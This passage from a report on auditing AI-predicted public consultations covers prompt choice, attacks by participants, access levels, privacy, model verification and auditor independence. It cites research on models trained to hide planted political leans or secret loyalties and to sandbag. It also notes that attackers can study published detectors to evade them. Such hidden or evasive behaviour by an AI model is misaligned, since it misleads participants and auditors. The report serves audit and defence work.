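If exaggerating often helps participants get the result they want, the organiser should change the selection rule, because better predictions won't solve the problem. They could make it worse, since a more accurate model would reproduce a misstated opinion more closely.

### How much the organiser's choices matter

An organiser can steer the result without a hostile prompt by running many reasonable versions and publishing the most convenient one. If approval figures for a statement have a standard deviation of 3 points across 20 versions, the highest would be about 5.6 points above the average, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

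Experiments on simulated survey respondents suggest that the choice of version can matter much more than this. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, simulated 85 real people's answers to two psychological questionnaires using 252 versions of the set-up. These differed in the model, its randomness or reasoning effort, the personal details in the prompt, and whether the model answered the questions one at a time or together. The versions varied widely in how well they ranked people, reproduced the spread of answers and matched the correlation between the questionnaires. A version that did well on one of these measures often did badly on another, so an organiser could defend very different versions by choosing a measure that favoured them.

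Cummins also reran part of a published study in 66 ways. The study had compared how answers to different questions were related in real and simulated respondents. The correlation between the real and simulated patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, depending on the version. A researcher could therefore have reported either that the simulation worked well or that it hardly worked, without making an obvious mistake.

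*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that researchers who use models to label texts can produce a false finding through their choice of model and prompt. When there was no real difference between two groups of texts, at least one tested combination of model and prompt still showed a statistically significant difference 94.4% of the time. Allowing only the best-performing models did not solve the problem. The study recommends that researchers register all the combinations in advance and report the results of every one.

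These experiments didn't involve consultations, but an auditor can use the same approach. Before seeing any results, the auditor lists models, prompts and settings that a reasonable organiser might have used, and drops any that predict held-out responses poorly. The auditor then runs them all on the same opinions and candidate statements. Here is part of an invented report on four models with six prompts each:

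| Statement on the published slate | Versions that also selected it | Lowest and highest predicted approval | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies should delete chats on request | 24 of 24 | 71% to 78% | 74% |
| Users should be able to turn personalisation off | 21 of 24 | 63% to 74% | 70% |
| Chatbots should adapt to a user's values | 8 of 24 | 44% to 66% | 66% |

The first two statements hardly depend on the organiser's choices, but the third is usually left off the slate. The organiser published the highest of the 24 approval figures. A version picked at random would have a 1 in 24 chance, or about 4%, of having the highest figure. That is suspicious but doesn't prove manipulation, since the organiser may have had a good reason to prefer that model. Random variation between runs may also explain some of the range in the figures.

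The auditor also chooses which prompts to test, and a list of nearly identical prompts would make any result look robust. The list should therefore include the versions that critics of the consultation would have chosen. The auditor should also vary the rating scale, the number of places on the slate and the way the organiser condenses long answers.

### What a failed attack shows

When an attack fails, the auditor learns that one method did not work against one version of the system. A series of failures can support a broader conclusion if the auditor draws the attacks at random from a fixed list. If 59 attacks drawn this way all fail, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the attacks on the list would succeed, by the same calculation as for large prediction errors.

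Real attackers will choose their own attacks rather than draw from the auditor's list. They can practise on their own copy of the model and submit only what works. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. The detector in the UK study caught 99.3% of attacks, but the researchers had written those attacks themselves, from 40 templates. Gudiño-Rosero warns that attackers can study any published detector and design texts to get past it.

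Attacks can also fail because the testers lack skill. The auditor can check for this by running the same attacks on a copy of the system without its defences. If they fail there too, the test provides little evidence about the defences.

A report on failed attacks should state how many attacks the testers tried, how long they spent, what they knew about the system and whether they could revise an attack after it failed. If two testers who know the prompt spend a week improving their attacks and still fail, that is better evidence of security than the failure of a thousand attacks copied from a public list.

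## What access to data and model internals each test needs

An auditor can run most tests of a preference-predicting model without access to its internals. The auditor mainly needs the exact prompts, what the participants wrote, and a record of the predictions, all of which the organiser holds.

| Test | The model | Prompts and code | Participants' data | Logs | Contact with participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
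| Predicting hidden ratings | Outputs | Prediction prompt | Written answers and ratings | No | No |
| Having the original participants rate the winning statements | No | No | A code linking each person to their predictions | Saved predictions | Yes |
| Rewording the prompt or input | Outputs | Prediction prompt | Some written answers | No | No |
| Attacks by participants | Outputs | All | Written answers, plus invented ones | No | No |
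| Varying the organiser's choices | Outputs of several models | All | Written answers | Earlier runs | No |
| Recomputing the slate from the predictions | No | Selection code | No | Saved predictions, without names | No |
| Confirming which system produced the result | Outputs of the same version | All | Written answers | Complete | No |
| Looking for a planted political lean | Outputs; weights and training data help | Prediction and writing prompts | Some written answers | No | Helpful |

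An auditor can best check the published result by having the original participants rate the winning statements, which requires no access to the model. If the organiser saved the predictions, the auditor can run this check even after the developer has withdrawn the model. But the participants must be reachable and willing, so the organiser should ask at the start for permission to contact them again.

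### Black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a system and see its outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights, its internal activity and the ability to train it further. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing the probabilities of the model's possible answers. Outside-the-box access covers information about how people built and used the system, including code, documentation, training data and internal test results.

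An auditor who can query GPT-4o through OpenAI does not yet have black-box access to a consultation system that combines GPT-4o with a particular prompt. The auditor also needs the prompt, or else a way to submit a participant's text and a statement to the organiser's own system. Submitting inputs to the organiser's system would let the organiser keep the prompt secret. The auditor could then measure accuracy but could not test how much the result depends on the prompt's wording.

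Some prediction methods use a little grey-box access. Fish and colleagues used GPT-4o's probabilities in the abortion pilot, so an auditor who could see only the model's written answer could not reproduce their predictions exactly.

Casper and colleagues give several reasons why black-box access is not enough. A system has too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they can miss rare failures. They also can't test parts of the system separately, such as a filter that blocks certain inputs. A developer who knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

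Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that black-box access is the minimum any auditor should have. Their main reason is that an answer to an auditor's query definitely comes from the system, while other evidence is less conclusive. An organiser's documents, for instance, might describe a prompt that someone replaced before the consultation. Black-box tests also reveal no trade secrets, cost relatively little and still work when the developer changes the system's internals.

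The two papers' positions are closer than they may seem. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is sometimes insufficient because it can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer follows good practice. But they think auditors often don't need access to the whole training process, since an audit method that has to work for many systems can't be tailored to each one. Casper and colleagues want access to increase with the level of scrutiny.

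An auditor has far fewer inputs to check once a consultation is finished. In the abortion pilot, the procedure wrote at most 35 drafts for 100 participants, so no more than 3,500 approval predictions could have affected the slate. To group similar people, the team also had GPT-4o rate how well each person's views matched 50 features, which added 5,000 ratings. An auditor with complete logs could examine all of these. If the organiser wants approval for future consultations, the auditor again faces too many possible inputs, because nobody knows what participants will write.

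Outside-the-box access, such as access to source code, is more valuable here than white-box access, and much of it is easy to give. A selection algorithm is short, so an auditor can read it and quickly see whether the organiser ran the slow version that the theorem on representation covers. The auditor could not tell this from the finished slate. Casper and colleagues recount that Google, lobbying the EU over its AI Act in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code. That may be true of a system with millions of lines of code, but not of a short selection algorithm.

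The burden of proof determines who is disadvantaged by missing access. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a statistical test whose starting assumption works like a legal presumption. If the organiser shares too few answers to rule out a large error, an auditor who presumes the predictions are accurate will pass the system, so the organiser benefits from sharing little. If the organiser must instead show that the error is small, the same data are not enough, which gives the organiser a reason to share more.

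### What weights would add

Access to the weights could help an auditor look for a bias deliberately trained into a model. For example, someone might train a model to overestimate stakeholders' support for statements that oppose regulating AI. If the bias appears only with certain statements, a test on randomly chosen ones may miss it.

Researchers study this problem by planting a behaviour in a model and having others look for it. Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the way its training rewarded it, and three of the four teams that examined the model found the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 planted behaviours, including scepticism about AI regulation and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and was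 trained further to hide it.

An AI investigator, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end, and one correct guess counted as success. The table shows some of the results:

| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus starting the model's replies for it | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
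| Chat, plus having the model continue plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus altering internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools need only black-box access, but they worked this well only when a second model wrote many varied prompts for them. Without those prompts, they did no better than ordinary chat. The last tool requires white-box access, and it did harm because it often made models report faults they didn't have.

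Other white-box tools were more useful on some models. For one model that opposed AI regulation, the investigator identified this opposition in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat. A tool that breaks the model's internal activity into recognisable concepts raised this to 8 runs, and one that describes the activity in words raised it to 14. Two of the black-box tools raised it to 15. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool improved on ordinary chat's success rate by more than about two percentage points.

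Weights may still be useful despite these results. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small and rather old model that often failed to make good use of the evidence it found, and a better one might learn more from the same tools. Some commercial services also don't let customers start a model's reply or have it continue plain text, so an auditor of a rented model may be closer to the 35.5%.

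Smaller experiments also give mixed results. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) found that white-box tools beat simple questioning but did worse than other attacks. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team tried to identify models that deliberately underperformed. It classified one of five models correctly at first and two of five once it could also train them, which is still worse than guessing. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that black-box audits missed a planted loyalty to a politician when the auditors didn't know whom it favoured, and usually missed it even when they did. Screening the training data exposed it. If a developer will share only one thing, the training data may be more useful than the weights.

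In a consultation, an auditor can also measure the effect of a lean without finding its cause. If errors were like those in the abortion pilot, an auditor could use ratings from 100 people to estimate the average error for one statement to within about 0.23 of a level, and so could clearly detect a lean that raised predictions by half a level. The auditor could not tell whether somebody had planted the lean, but the published approval figure would be wrong whether or not they had.

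This doesn't work for detecting bias in the writing step, because if the model doesn't draft statements in favour of regulation, people have none to rate. The auditor could instead have people or other models write statements from the same opinions and check whether any of them deserved a place on the slate.

### When the organiser rents the model

Many organisers will use a commercial model and have no weights to share. They can still provide prompts, code, participants' answers and logs, which are enough for every test in the table except a search of the weights or training data.

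Auditors need the developer to answer other questions. Only OpenAI can search GPT-4o's training data for a consultation's published responses, or say what it did to test the model for political bias. Boehmer and colleagues acknowledge that because GPT-4o is opaque, there are no guarantees about the answers it gives their system. An organiser can ask the developer for a written statement on these points, but an auditor should report it as the developer's claim, not as a finding.

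Running the same inputs through models from several developers is a partial substitute. If one model rates statements against regulation much higher than the others do, the auditor knows to collect human ratings of those statements. But agreement between the models proves little in a consultation about chatbots, because the developers all sell chatbots and may have similar interests. The models' training data may also overlap.

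An organiser could instead use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep. This wouldn't necessarily reduce accuracy, since training on people's rankings can matter more than a model's size. An auditor could then examine the weights and rerun the predictions years later. But many developers publish a model's weights without its training data, so the auditor might still lack the evidence that worked best in Lamerton and Roger's experiment.

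An organiser who trains a rented model on participants' choices also cannot give it to an auditor once the provider has removed it. OpenAI says that customers will no longer be able to start new fine-tuning jobs themselves from January 6, 2027, and that it will remove existing fine-tuned versions along with the models they are based on.

### Participants' privacy

The written answers needed for predictions can also identify the people who wrote them. In the abortion pilot, each participant wrote 124 to 1,324 words about their views and what they based them on. The system's summaries included details of each person's background.

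Removing names is not enough to anonymize a text. If a text reveals two unrelated facts about its author, such as an unusual job and the town they live in, and each is true of one US adult in a thousand, then only about 260 of the roughly 260 million US adults will match both. A third such fact will usually leave only the author. Friends and colleagues may need even less information to identify the author.

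Participants may also not have agreed to an audit. Someone who shares a story about a pregnancy to inform a consultation has not necessarily agreed to let a second organisation read it or use it to test next year's model. The simplest solution is to ask at the start for separate permissions to share answers with an auditor, contact the person again, and publish their answers. Some people will refuse to share their answers with an auditor, so the organiser should report how many did and how their predicted ratings differed from everyone else's.

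Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards for developers' secrets that can also protect participants. In a secure room, the auditor works with the original texts on a computer that nobody can copy files from. This keeps the test accurate but makes it slower and more expensive. The organiser should not control what the auditor can run there. If the model is rented, each test sends the texts back to its developer, so the room alone does not keep them private.

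Redaction takes less work, but it changes the model's input. If the organiser replaces "as a midwife, I have seen what happens when the law is unclear" with "as a health worker, I have a view on the law", the prediction may change. The organiser could run the model on both versions and give the auditor the two sets of predicted ratings without the original texts. A small difference between them would suggest that the redacted texts are good enough for testing. The auditor would still have to watch the run or trust the organiser to do it correctly.

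New volunteers can agree to everything in advance, including publication, but auditors can't use their answers to test the predictions that determined the slate. People who agree to publish their views on abortion may also differ from those who don't.

The auditor doesn't need the texts for every test. To check the winning statements, the auditor can have the organiser or the recruitment company send its questions to participants, and receive only a code number, a predicted rating and a real rating for each person. Cen and Alur point out that EU regulators must limit their handling of personal data to what is necessary and proportionate. By that standard, an auditor should start with this test and ask for the texts only if they are needed to explain the results.

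### Confirming that the audited system produced the result

An organiser could, perhaps by accident, give the auditor a better system than the one used for the consultation. To rule this out, the auditor needs the exact model version, prompts, settings and code used in the consultation, and a log of every input and output.

Auditors need to know the exact release of the model, not just the product name. Boehmer and colleagues specify that PROSE used GPT-4o-2024-11-20. OpenAI will shut down that release on January 14, 2027, along with the GPT-4.1 release from April 2025. It announced this three months ahead, although its stated minimum notice for generally available models is six months. After the shutdown, some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity, but nobody else outside OpenAI will be able to rerun the PROSE experiments on the original model.

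Organisers should also keep their own copies of their prompts rather than rely on the provider to store them. OpenAI set November 30, 2026 as the end date for a feature that stored reusable prompts on its servers, and told customers to move the text into their own code.

Rerunning the selection code on the saved predictions should reproduce the published slate and the assignment of people to statements exactly, and any difference needs an explanation.

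New predictions will match the saved ones only approximately. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) notes that GPT-4o's probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers averaged 100 repeats. An auditor can run the logged inputs twice and use the difference between the two runs as a benchmark. If the runs differ from each other by 0.03 of a level on average, a log that differs from them by 0.04 is credible. A difference of 0.4 means that the model, the prompt or the log has probably changed.

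Rerunning all the predictions, rather than a sample, is worthwhile. If an organiser changed 20 of 3,500 saved predictions to get a favourite statement onto the slate, a random check of 59 would include at least one changed prediction only about 29% of the time. Rerunning all 3,500 would cost about $220 at the price Fish and colleagues paid in their side experiment.

The writing step is harder to repeat because it is partly random. In the abortion pilot, the team picked the 50 features at random and built some groups around randomly chosen participants. Recording the random seed, the number that starts the computer's sequence of random choices, would let an auditor reproduce both selections, but not the wording of the drafts, because GPT-4o generated text partly at random. GPT-4o also occasionally returned badly formatted output, which the team ignored, so some rounds had fewer drafts than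 planned. The auditor should test the logged drafts and use the log to check that bad formatting explains every missing one.

The log should also record each decision to remove a participant and the reason for it, and the auditor should see the removed answers. Fish and colleagues removed a few participants whose answers were extremely low-effort or written by a language model. That is reasonable, but an organiser could use the same rule to remove inconvenient opinions.

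A provider might also serve a different model from the one it advertises, such as a smaller version that costs less to run. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) treats this as a statistical test of whether the outputs come from the same distribution as those of the promised model. An auditor typically needs outputs from a trusted copy to run such a test. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) assumes that the auditor has the full model locally and allows for providers who substitute another model only some of the time.

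Honest providers can run the same model with different software and settings, which complicates the comparison. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for these differences. In a test on real providers of two model families, it kept false alarms within its limit for all 26 ordinary honest services. It could detect a 10% rate of substitution with a few hundred requests, which cost cents, and a few minutes of computing by the auditor.

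That test is practical for any consultation, but it works only if the auditor has a copy of the model to compare with, and OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's weights. The auditor can instead send a few hundred fixed prompts on the day of the consultation, store the answers and send the prompts again during the audit. Similar answers would show that the service had not changed much, but not that it ever used the advertised model. Timing also matters for open-weight models, because a test run in March can't show which model answered in January.

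Cryptography can provide stronger evidence, though some methods take much more work than others. Publishing a hash, a short code computed from a file, takes almost none. If the organiser publishes a hash of the predictions before the auditor collects human answers, anyone can later confirm that the file has not changed. The file should include a long random string, because otherwise someone could guess its contents and check each guess against the hash. If the file held a single rating from 0 to 4, five guesses would be enough. A hash doesn't show which model made the predictions.

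To show that a particular model computed an answer, the provider would need to supply a mathematical proof or use hardware that certifies what it ran. Brundage and colleagues reserve hardware checks and formally verified cryptographic records for the most demanding audits, which they consider infeasible today. They estimate that such audits could cost several million dollars a year, though this covers far more than the cryptography. A consultation with that much money would do better to spend it on collecting answers from people.

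### Which assurance level a consultation audit could reach

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that build the most advanced models. The higher the level, the less the auditor has to rely on the company's word.

| Level | Typical length | Access | Rough cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, answer probabilities, some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
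| 2. Moderate | Months | Some access to internals, samples of training and test logs, interviews with staff | $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years | All models and training data, with authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
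| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only the first level was achievable immediately. They expected the second to become practical by mid-2026 and believed the third and fourth might follow in 2027 if significant investment began soon.

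A consultation doesn't fit neatly into one level, because the auditor can usually learn much more about the organiser than about the model's developer. The second level involves repeating a sample of the company's internal tests, reading records of its decisions and interviewing staff about what happened in practice. An auditor could do all of this for a consultation run by a few people, and could even repeat every test, so the second level is a realistic goal for the organiser's own work.

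An organiser who rents a model may not get even the first level of access, which includes several versions of the model, the ability to switch off its safety filters, and written statements about its training. Ordinary customers get little of this, so the organiser would need the developer to cooperate or to have already published the results of such an audit. With an open-weight model, the auditor could examine the weights but would still need the developer's records to see how the developer trained it.

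The third and fourth levels address dangers that hardly arise in a consultation, such as a company secretly training another model. They also involve years of monitoring, while most consultations end within weeks or months.

The cost estimates are for audits of large companies and would be far too high for a consultation with 100 participants. Repeating the predictions might cost a few hundred dollars if the organiser has kept good records, and paying 100 people $10 each to rate the slate would cost $1,000. Most of the remaining cost would be the auditor's time.

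Reporting a single access level for the whole audit would hide the difference between the auditor's access to the organiser's work and to the developer's. An auditor could instead write: "We reproduced the slate from the saved predictions, reran every prediction and compared the five winning statements with participants' own ratings. We did not examine how OpenAI trained the model."

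## Who could carry out a credible audit

Most people who read an audit report cannot repeat the work, so they have to decide whether to trust the auditor. They have good reason to if the auditor:

- has no stake in the slate, the consultation or the model
- knows how to survey people and how to test language models
- can choose its own tests and publish what it finds
- is acceptable to the people whose views the model predicts

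Few organisations are skilled in both machine learning and survey sampling. Machine-learning researchers might rerun every prediction correctly but compare them with ratings from an unrepresentative group, such as the people who replied to an email, while pollsters might draw an excellent sample but not notice that the organiser had switched to a newer model. Finding an auditor that participants will accept can be harder than finding one with the right skills. In a consultation on abortion, participants on one side may distrust an auditor whose staff all seem to be on the other, however careful the work.

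### The candidates

| | Stake in the result | Skills | Freedom to test and publish | Acceptance by participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | Usually low, unless colleagues built the system | Both, often in separate departments | High | Varies, especially on divisive topics |
| Specialist AI evaluators | Few ties to organisers, some to developers | Strong on models, weaker on surveys | Depends on the contract | Most people have never heard of them |
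| Government institutes | High if the government commissioned the consultation | Strong on models and measurement | Depends on their legal position | Depends on trust in the government |
| Polling and survey companies | Some sell simulated respondents, others compete with them | Strong on surveys, mixed on models | Depends on the contract | Fairly good |
| Civil-society groups | Often want a particular policy or promote public-input tools | Varies widely | Usually high | High among supporters |
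| A panel of participants | Every member has an interest in the slate | Needs expert help | High if the organiser does not run it | Probably the highest |

For most consultations, the best lead auditor would probably be a university team of survey researchers and computer scientists. Academics can usually publish without a client's permission, and universities already have procedures for handling people's personal answers. But academics built both generative social choice systems, so an organiser could easily end up hiring the builders' close colleagues.

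Specialist evaluators are better at red-teaming and at confirming which model produced a result. They would still need to examine the software around the model, which in a consultation includes the selection algorithm. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, warns that an evaluator who tests only a model may miss the effect of the surrounding software. She also says that inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare.

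Government institutes are building relevant expertise. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a US government programme that tests models on blind datasets, which makes it harder for developers to prepare for the questions. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) gives third-party evaluators guidance on automated tests, on behalf of ten members including the US, the UK and the EU. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) explains that these tests score each answer without direct human judgement, often using a language model. Automated scoring suits many perturbation tests, but a held-out comparison needs answers from people. An institute would also not be a third party if its own government had commissioned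 the consultation.

Survey companies know how to draw a sample and persuade people to reply, but some, such as Qualtrics, also sell simulated survey responses, the kind of prediction an auditor would check. Companies that sell only human responses benefit if such predictions look inaccurate, and Verasight had this interest when it tested digital twins. Professional rules help a little. Under the 2025 revision of the international code from the research association ESOMAR and the International Chamber of Commerce, researchers should be open about their use of AI and synthetic data. But a client who knows that a model produced the answers still does not know how often they are wrong.

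The Collective Intelligence Project combines several of these roles. It tests how well models represent demographic groups, and it helped create a forum of independent evaluators and the forum's standard, AEF-1, for the conditions that third-party evaluators need. It also runs consultations that use AI to facilitate and translate discussion, and it wants governments and AI companies to be using its tools as a standing source of public input by 2027. It would be a poor choice to audit its own consultations, and it would have an interest in the public trusting such methods even when auditing another organization's. It could still give useful advice on test design.

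A panel of participants could judge whether the auditor is asking the right questions, but it could not check the code or calculate a margin of error. It would not be a third party, since its members care what the slate contains. The auditor should draw the members by lot, because the organiser might pick only people who liked the consultation.

These strengths complement each other. A university team could collect the human ratings, a specialist evaluator could try to steer the result, and a panel could oversee both. Brundage and colleagues also suggest consortia and subcontracting when one auditor lacks some of the necessary expertise.

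### What AI companies let outside assessors publish

The closest recent precedents are agreements that let outsiders examine AI companies' safety work. Under such agreements, an auditor can have good access and still be unable to tell readers much.

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* that staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, now had "employee-like access". Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions within set categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

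OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can have confidential information redacted and ask assessors to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception.

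| | What the assessor can examine | What the company can do to the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, under earlier terms | The internal version of the risk report | Veto it or redact any part |
| METR at Anthropic, under the October terms | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors can | Require redactions in set categories, but not veto findings |
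| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts | Request redactions of non-public information, and bar results about models used only inside OpenAI |

The review with the weaker formal protections was redacted less. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say Anthropic could have vetoed their review but made no redactions, and that they changed none of their conclusions. METR later had much deeper access to study how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes Anthropic's right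 to redact "any non-public information", which sounds broader than the set categories. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers.

Greater access probably explains much of the difference, because the reviewers who had seen only one company report had fewer secrets to reveal. A veto can still do harm, because if a company blocks a report entirely, the public may never learn that it existed.

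METR could at least tell readers that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. It could also publicly disagree with Anthropic. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the assessors agree with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but think the models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

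Apollo's agreement with OpenAI limits what it can publish, and a similar limit would matter a great deal in a consultation. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Suppose an employee of a consultation's organiser tells the auditor that the team tried 20 prompts and kept the one with the best slate. Under the same rule, the auditor could report this only if the organiser confirmed it or the logs showed the other 19 runs.

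Access to staff is also limited. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who says only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such arrangements exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable.

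These terms also limit the auditor's freedom to choose tests. OpenAI has described its earlier external testing as open-ended work in which outside teams apply their own methods. In the new pilot, Transluce can use some of its own tools, but OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it requested, which requests OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Any auditor could easily adopt that practice.

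Goodfire's role is the furthest from a third-party audit. It will analyse the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve safety, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz says this looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down. The work may be very useful, but calling it an independent check on OpenAI would be misleading.

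A consultation organiser has fewer good reasons for secrecy than an AI company. It should mainly need to protect participants' identities, so a contract could limit redactions to personal information and unfixed security weaknesses. The contract could give the organiser two weeks to point out factual errors, then let the auditor publish even if the organiser objects. Transluce will send its unredacted findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A participants' panel could similarly receive a report with nothing removed except details that would identify other participants.

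### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on organisers for work has a reason to avoid upsetting them. It might lose the next contract after one harsh report, even if nobody asks it to change a finding.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will fund the consulting company Accenture to test its models, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better but said that neither exists yet. By December 15, 2026, it aims to propose how governments could support outside evaluators.

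An auditor that refuses payment from a developer can still be funded by that developer's employees. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 6% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations. These donors do not control its findings, and Transluce bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems. A reader could still wonder whether Transluce would be equally hard on both companies, though it does disclose the donations so that readers can judge.

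Some of the best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories were instead randomly assigned an auditor. A central pool paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other teams rechecked some of their measurements. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment.

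A similar pool could work for consultations. If 20 organisers each paid $10,000, a board that ran no consultations could use the $200,000 to pay auditors chosen by lot. An auditor's findings would then not affect their chance of getting the next job.

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors, along with several further safeguards:

- Auditors must disclose their financial relationships. For a consultation, this should cover money from the organiser, the model's developer and their competitors.
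- Standard terms of engagement make it harder for clients to shop around for a lenient auditor.
- People who move between industry and auditing, in either direction, observe a cooling-off period. Someone who wrote the organiser's prompts last month could not join the audit this month.
- Auditors define their own measures instead of only confirming the client's.
- A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" can hold auditors to account, for example by withdrawing their accreditation.

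The last proposal is modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit US-listed companies. A body for consultations alone would be excessive, but one that oversees AI auditors more widely could cover consultations too. That body could send a second team to repeat a random sample of audits, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write these proposals, and those organizations could benefit from greater demand for outside assessments. However, the proposed safeguards would restrict auditors as well as companies.

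Cost is a more practical objection. The computing may be cheap, but two people working for three weeks at $800 a day each would cost $24,000. A small charity might not be able to afford that, and then only well-funded organisers could advertise an independent check. A sensible compromise would be to match the audit to the consequences. For a consultation that feeds into a local discussion, the auditor might only ask the participants to rate the winning statements. If a government plans to base national rules on the slate, the full audit is worth $24,000 because it could show that the predictions are wrong.

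### What happened when New York City required audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, is a cautionary example of mandatory audits. It covers certain software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must have tested the software for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The auditor cannot have helped develop or use the software, and cannot have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but can be paid for the audit.

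In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer that posts nothing is ignoring the law or isn't covered by it.

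Enforcement did little to clear this up. In 2025, New York's State Comptroller examined the city agency's enforcement of the law. The agency had found one case of non-compliance among the 32 companies it reviewed. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

A law for consultations would have the same problem if it applied only when a model "substantially influenced" the slate. An organiser could say that staff made the final choice because they read the statements before publishing them. It would be simpler to apply the law whenever an organiser used any approval predictions to choose statements, which an auditor can check in the code.

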